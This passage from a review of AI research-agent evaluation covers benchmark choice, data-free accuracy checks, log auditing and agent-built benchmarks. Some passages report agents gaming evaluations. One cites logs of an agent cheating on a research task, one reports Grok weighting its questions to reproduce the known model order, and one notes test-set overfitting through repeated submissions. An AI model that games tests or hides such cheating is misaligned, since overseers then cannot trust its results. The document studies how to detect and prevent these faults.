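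To test whether a reviewer encourages benchmark chasing, an experimenter could write four versions of each manuscript with the same method and prose. Two would report a small gain and two would report none. In each pair, one version would use a saturated benchmark and the other a benchmark with plenty of headroom. If the gain raised the acceptance rate on the saturated benchmark, the reviewer would be rewarding a result that shows very little. If it raised the rate equally on both, the reviewer would be ignoring headroom.

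The experiment would need nearly 400 manuscripts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in acceptance from 50% to 60%, if each version used different manuscripts. It would usually need fewer if all four versions came from the same manuscripts. The same approach could test the models that choose among experiments during a run. Luo and colleagues gave those models five candidates from one dataset, and a follow-up could give them candidates from five datasets with different amounts of room for improvement.

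## Choosing an evaluation target and auditing the agent's choice

A designer can catch a poor evaluation target without knowing what AI reviewers reward. A person or a script can check the target itself, ideally before the agent has used up its budget.

An evaluation target is informative if the agent could plausibly get a result on it that would change a researcher's answer to the question under study. Several conditions make this more likely, and each can be checked.

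| Condition | Check | Support for the check |
|---|---|---|
| The target bears on a question | The agent writes down the question, the result that would mean yes and the result that would mean no | Reasoning only |
| There is room for a visible gain | Someone compares the smallest gain worth having with the headroom and the noise floor | Statistics, but no trial with agents |
| The gain isn't peculiar to one dataset | The agent repeats its final comparison on a second, less used target | Reasoning and individual cases |
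| Choosing a version doesn't use up the test set | A separate program holds the test set until the agent has chosen | Experiments show the fault, but nobody has tested the remedy |
| List order doesn't decide the choice | The designer shuffles the list and has the agent choose again | As above |
| High scores don't attract the agent | The designer withholds published scores while the agent chooses | An experiment compared both conditions |
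| The score depends on the data | A model attempts the benchmark without the data | Experiments on a few benchmarks |

Withholding published scores from the agent has the most direct support. When Luo and colleagues left them out, AI Scientist-v2 stopped favouring easy datasets, although its picks were then no better than random ones. Withholding scores would probably have less effect with real benchmarks, because the datasets in that test had meaningless names, whereas an agent that sees the name CIFAR-10 can roughly estimate the scores from its training.

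The headroom check needs scores, but the designer can still withhold them from the agent by splitting the choice into two steps. The agent first shortlists benchmarks by relevance, and a script then uses the current scores to remove the saturated ones. This would also help an agent whose knowledge of leaderboards is out of date.

Shuffling the list of benchmarks is useful when the agent chooses several times, from a newly shuffled list each time. A single shuffle doesn't improve the choice, and Agent Laboratory usually took the first four benchmarks however the list was ordered. An agent that always takes the first four of 20 has a (4/20)³, or 0.8%, chance of picking a given benchmark from three shuffled lists in a row. A benchmark picked all three times was therefore probably chosen for a reason other than its position, though that reason could just be its fame.

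Good indirect evidence supports hiding the test set, since reversing the test scores changed which experiments both systems selected. The separate program should also limit the number of submissions, because an agent that submits 50 versions and sees 50 scores can pick the one that scores best on the test set without opening the file.

The second target should be less widely used than the first, because models and methods have had less opportunity to adapt to it. The agent has to name this target before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could try several and report only the one whose results agree with those from the first.

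The check on the question matters most because it can reject a target that passes every other check, but it has the least evidence behind it. Kanke's agents named a hypothesis and a threshold in advance, but the study did not compare them with agents that didn't. Du and Chung used a Supervisor that made agents justify their directions, but did not test it separately from Meta Reflection.

### Correct answers without the data

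The last check in the table comes from *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), which tested whether agents that answer questions about a dataset actually use it. The multiple-choice questions came from BAISBench, a biology benchmark that draws on published studies of gene activity in single cells. Three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it.

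Zhang and Li also edited the data. One question was which gene marks endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in a tendon sample. When they deleted the correct answer, PECAM1, from the data, Claude Opus 5.5 noticed that it was missing but still chose it as "the only option left". In another version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and a muscle gene, so that the data supported the muscle gene. Eleven of the 16 runs, some of which used OpenAI models, still answered PECAM1.

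Across all questions, the Claude models followed reversed evidence in 61% of runs. Zhang and Li then counted a correct answer only if the agent also followed the reversed evidence and, when the evidence was missing, either changed its answer or reported that the data couldn't settle the question. By this standard, accuracy fell from 95% to 41%.

The agents could often analyse the data when they had to. On ten questions about genes, replacing the gene names with codes lowered accuracy without data from 87% to 27%, which is close to guessing, but barely changed accuracy with data. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%.

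A scientist might also distrust a file that contradicts well-established biology, so keeping the original answer isn't always a mistake. But most runs that kept it included no mention of a conflict. The study is also small, using 18 of the 193 questions in this part of BAISBench. These were chosen because a single statistic could settle them, and well-known marker genes may be unusually easy to remember. Zhang and Li had dropped four other candidate questions because the data didn't support the official answer.

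These results mean that headroom can mislead an agent choosing an evaluation target. If a model scores 83% without the data, a rise from 83% to 95% could come from better analysis or from a model that remembers more biology. The survey by Zhang and colleagues includes an example with low scores. On DiscoveryBench, where models infer hypotheses from datasets, Llama 3 scored 11.5 without the data and 12.1 with them. The score hardly measured what this model learned from the data, even though the benchmark appears to have plenty of headroom.

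### A proposal about rare animals

Suppose an agent proposes a training method that shows an image-recognition model rare categories more often than common ones. It plans to test the method on CIFAR-10 and expects to raise accuracy from 99.5% to 99.6%.

The proposal fails the first check because CIFAR-10 has the same number of pictures in every category, so no score on it can show whether the method helps with rare categories. It also fails the second check. About 0.5% of the test labels are wrong, so an accuracy of 99.5% is already at the ceiling.

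The designer asks the agent to choose again from a longer list without scores, presented in three shuffled orders. The agent picks the same collection each time. The collection contains pictures of 40 species taken by automatic cameras in a forest, and some species have only a few dozen training pictures. The agent proposes to measure accuracy on the 15 rarest species. It writes that a gain of at least 5 percentage points would support the method and a gain below 2 points would count against it.

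The test set has 600 pictures of these species, and the best published method gets 70% of them right, which leaves 180 mistakes. If 5% of the labels are wrong, the headroom is about 150 pictures. The agent hopes for a gain of 5 points, or 30 pictures. If the old and new methods disagree on 120 pictures, a p-value below 0.05 on McNemar's test requires a net gain of 22 pictures, or 3.7 points, so the agent could detect a 5-point gain.

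A failure would also be informative, because if the true gain were 5 points, sampling luck would produce a measured gain below 2 points only about 5% of the time. A measured gain of 3 points would be inconclusive, and the designer should know this before paying for the runs. Training noise adds to the uncertainty. If each method's accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1 point, five runs of each reduce the standard deviation of the difference between their average accuracies to about 0.6 points.

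The forest pictures need their own version of the no-data check. Each camera photographs the same background, and some rare species may appear at only one camera, so a model could guess the animal from the background. The designer can test this by blacking out the animals. If a model still gets 60% of the pictures right, most of the score depends little on recognising animals, and the agent should use test pictures from cameras not used in the training set.

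Finally, the agent names a second target, a little-used collection of photographs of fish on boats. A separate program holds both test sets. If the method helps with forest animals but not with fish, the agent can still report the first result but should make a narrower claim.

### What a log adds to the finished paper

A reviewer who sees only the finished paper may not know which other benchmarks the agent could have used. To test whether logs and code would help, Luo and colleagues built a hand-labelled set of 200 agent-run projects for each of four faults, half with the fault and half without. An AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project from the paper alone or from the paper, logs and code.

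The auditor assessed benchmark choice by checking whether the agent had picked the easiest benchmarks or ignored harder or more standard ones without a reason, whether the performance was suspiciously high, and whether the benchmarks suited the research question.

| Fault | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | Faults caught, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
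|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting results after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 67% | 27% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was of little help. Logs and code helped with all four faults. For benchmark choice, they raised the share of bad cases the auditor caught from 67% to 87%, but reduced false alarms only from 52% to 42%.

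Luo and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻⁷ for all four improvements. This doesn't fit the figures for benchmark choice, where the auditor judged 115 of 200 projects correctly from the paper and 145 with logs and code. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.002, which is still good evidence of an improvement.

The false alarms matter more in practice, because faulty projects may make up much less than half of the total. If 200 of 1,000 projects had a badly chosen benchmark, the auditor would catch 174 of them but also flag 336 of the 800 sound projects. Only 34% of the 510 flagged projects would have the fault. The false-alarm rate was measured on only 100 sound projects, and its sampling error alone means this share could be between about 30% and 40%.

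Such an audit is therefore a poor basis for rejecting a paper, but it works better as a first filter. Only 26 (5%) of the 490 projects it doesn't flag are faulty, so a human reviewer could skip nearly half of all projects and miss 13% of the faulty ones. Most flagged projects would be faulty only if the false-alarm rate fell below about 22% while the auditor still caught 87% of the faults.

An auditor that is run twice is likely to misjudge the same projects both times. If the two audits made independent mistakes, about 52% of the projects flagged by both would have the fault, so the actual share would probably be lower. Better logs might help more than a second audit. If the agent recorded which benchmarks it considered and why it rejected each one, the auditor wouldn't have to infer its reasons from the code.

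Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and a newer one might raise fewer false alarms, but results on a related task suggest that reading agents' logs is still hard. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave current models 169 logs in which an agent had cheated on a research task, and asked them to identify the exact commands responsible. The median log had 264 commands, one of which was part of the cheating. Claude Opus 5 did best, with an F1 score of 65 out of 100. Every log contained cheating, so the test doesn't show how often a model would accuse an honest agent.

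### Agents that build cheap substitutes for benchmarks

An agent could also avoid old benchmarks by building a new one. *EvalResearchBench* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can build cheap substitutes for expensive benchmarks.

Each of nine agents had three hours, $100 for its own inference and $100 for trial runs. It had to write at least 100 questions to test AI models on coding, office work and reasoning, along with grading code and weights. Zhang and colleagues then used each agent's questions to score 13 models and compared the scores with those from 14 established benchmarks. While working, the agents had access to only four of those models and to scores from only six of those benchmarks.

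One measure, pairwise agreement, is the share of model pairs that the new benchmark ranks in the same order as an established one. Random ordering would give 50%. The other also takes the size of the scores into account:

Score = 100 × 2 cov(x, y) / (var(x) + var(y) + (x̄ − ȳ)²)

where x is the new benchmark's scores and y the established one's. If the models' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a new benchmark that gives every model exactly 20 points too few has perfect pairwise agreement but a Score of only 33.

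The best pairwise agreement was 75%, for the benchmark built by xAI's Grok 4.7. No benchmark could have exceeded 91%, because the established ones sometimes rank models differently. The best Score was only 23, partly because scores on the established benchmarks also differ widely. The same six models average under 1% on one coding benchmark and 88% on another, so a single coding score can't match both.

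A simple alternative did nearly as well as the agents on pairwise agreement. Zhang and colleagues chose 16 public sources, fixed how many questions to take from each, and drew 120 questions in total at random. This test reached 68% agreement on the 12 models that completed it. Only four of the eight agents with complete results had higher agreement, two of them by less than a percentage point, though seven of the eight beat it on Score.

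The results also support keeping a second target hidden from the agent. Claude Fable 5.1's benchmark had the best Score on the six established benchmarks whose scores the agents could see, but ranked fourth on the eight hidden ones, where Grok's ranked first. Each agent had only one attempt, so another run could change the ranking.

Some of the new benchmarks had the same faults as old ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro tended to choose questions that code could grade easily. One letter-counting question included the answer, and a time-conversion question included the converted time. Scores on its coding and office-work questions were clustered near the maximum. This choice of questions looks like the streetlight effect, because ease of grading influenced what the benchmark measured.

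Grok chose question weights that reproduced the known order of the models it could test. As a result, six of its 20 office-work questions carried 94% of the score for that domain, and GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra all scored 100%. The new office-work test was therefore saturated for these three models from the start. When Zhang and colleagues gave all of Grok's questions equal weight, the overall Score rose from 22 to 37 and pairwise agreement hardly changed.

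The agents also corrected real mistakes. Astra noticed that a model had lost a point for omitting a statistic the question never requested, and it rewrote the question. Grok's benchmark cost about $9 to run on the whole panel, compared with $109 for Fable 5.1's.

### New benchmarks with and without human direction

In EvalResearchBench, people chose which benchmarks to imitate. Li and colleagues gave an agent more freedom in a second experiment, called AutoBenchmark. Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, had to build a difficult benchmark of ten tasks for research agents and revise it over ten rounds. After each round, it received comments from quality judges and the scores of two models, including Muse Spark itself.

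Li and colleagues varied how much direction a person gave the agent. The agent chose everything in one condition, received a sentence about what to measure in another, and received a detailed plan with selected sources in a third. The researchers then tested the best version of each benchmark on Claude Opus 5, which had not been used in the revisions.

| Benchmark | Human direction | Claude Opus 5's score |
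|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the agent | None | 98.0 |
| Judging whether authors' replies resolve reviewers' objections | One sentence | 83.1 |
| The same | Detailed plan and sources | 65.9 |
| Proposing ideas that aren't known dead ends | One sentence | 90.7 |
| The same | Detailed plan and sources | 84.4 |

The agent seems to have been unable to build a hard benchmark without help. It had been told to make the benchmark hard, so the score of 98 doesn't suggest that it was aiming for an easy one. But this was a single run, and the agent chose its own subject, so the score isn't directly comparable with the others.

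The scores are also imprecise because there are only ten tasks. The standard error of a score near 66 could be as high as 15 points, depending on how much the tasks differ. The 6-point drop for research ideas could easily be noise. The 17-point drop for reviewers' objections is more convincing because Muse Spark's score fell by 41 points and the score of Nemotron, another model kept out of the revisions, fell by 42.

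Human direction during the work also seemed to help. On a third benchmark, about repairing faulty training code, the agent had made little progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two ways. In one, the agent finished the benchmark alone. In the other, a person told it to use jobs lasting several hours, complete source files and tests of how the repaired code behaves. Muse Spark scored 88 on the benchmark the agent finished alone and 64 on the one built with human direction.

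A low score can also mean that tasks are broken, which is why AutoBenchmark has quality judges. They found answers in files that the models could read, well-known bugs that the models had probably memorised, and a source that the agent cited but never retrieved. They also rejected a version with the lowest score so far in its run, because its tasks weren't feasible. But the judges were also Muse Spark, so they may have shared some blind spots with the agent that wrote the tasks.

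A new benchmark avoids some of the problems with old ones, since it has no leaderboard to chase and no model has trained on the finished test. But someone has to show that its score measures something worth knowing, and an established benchmark may already have years of evidence on this. Comparing the new scores with those of older benchmarks helps only if the older ones are sound. EvalResearchBench uses 14 benchmarks as a standard, including SWE-bench Verified, so a new benchmark could agree more closely with that standard by reproducing the effects of SWE-bench Verified's broken tests.

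The risk is greater when the same agent also develops the method under test, because it can write tasks that suit the method. AI Scientist-v2's 100% scores on substitute data show how misleading such results can be. A laboratory could have one agent write the benchmark and another develop the method, while a person sets the question. Neither study tested this arrangement, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that the person should give the agent writing the benchmark more than one sentence of direction.
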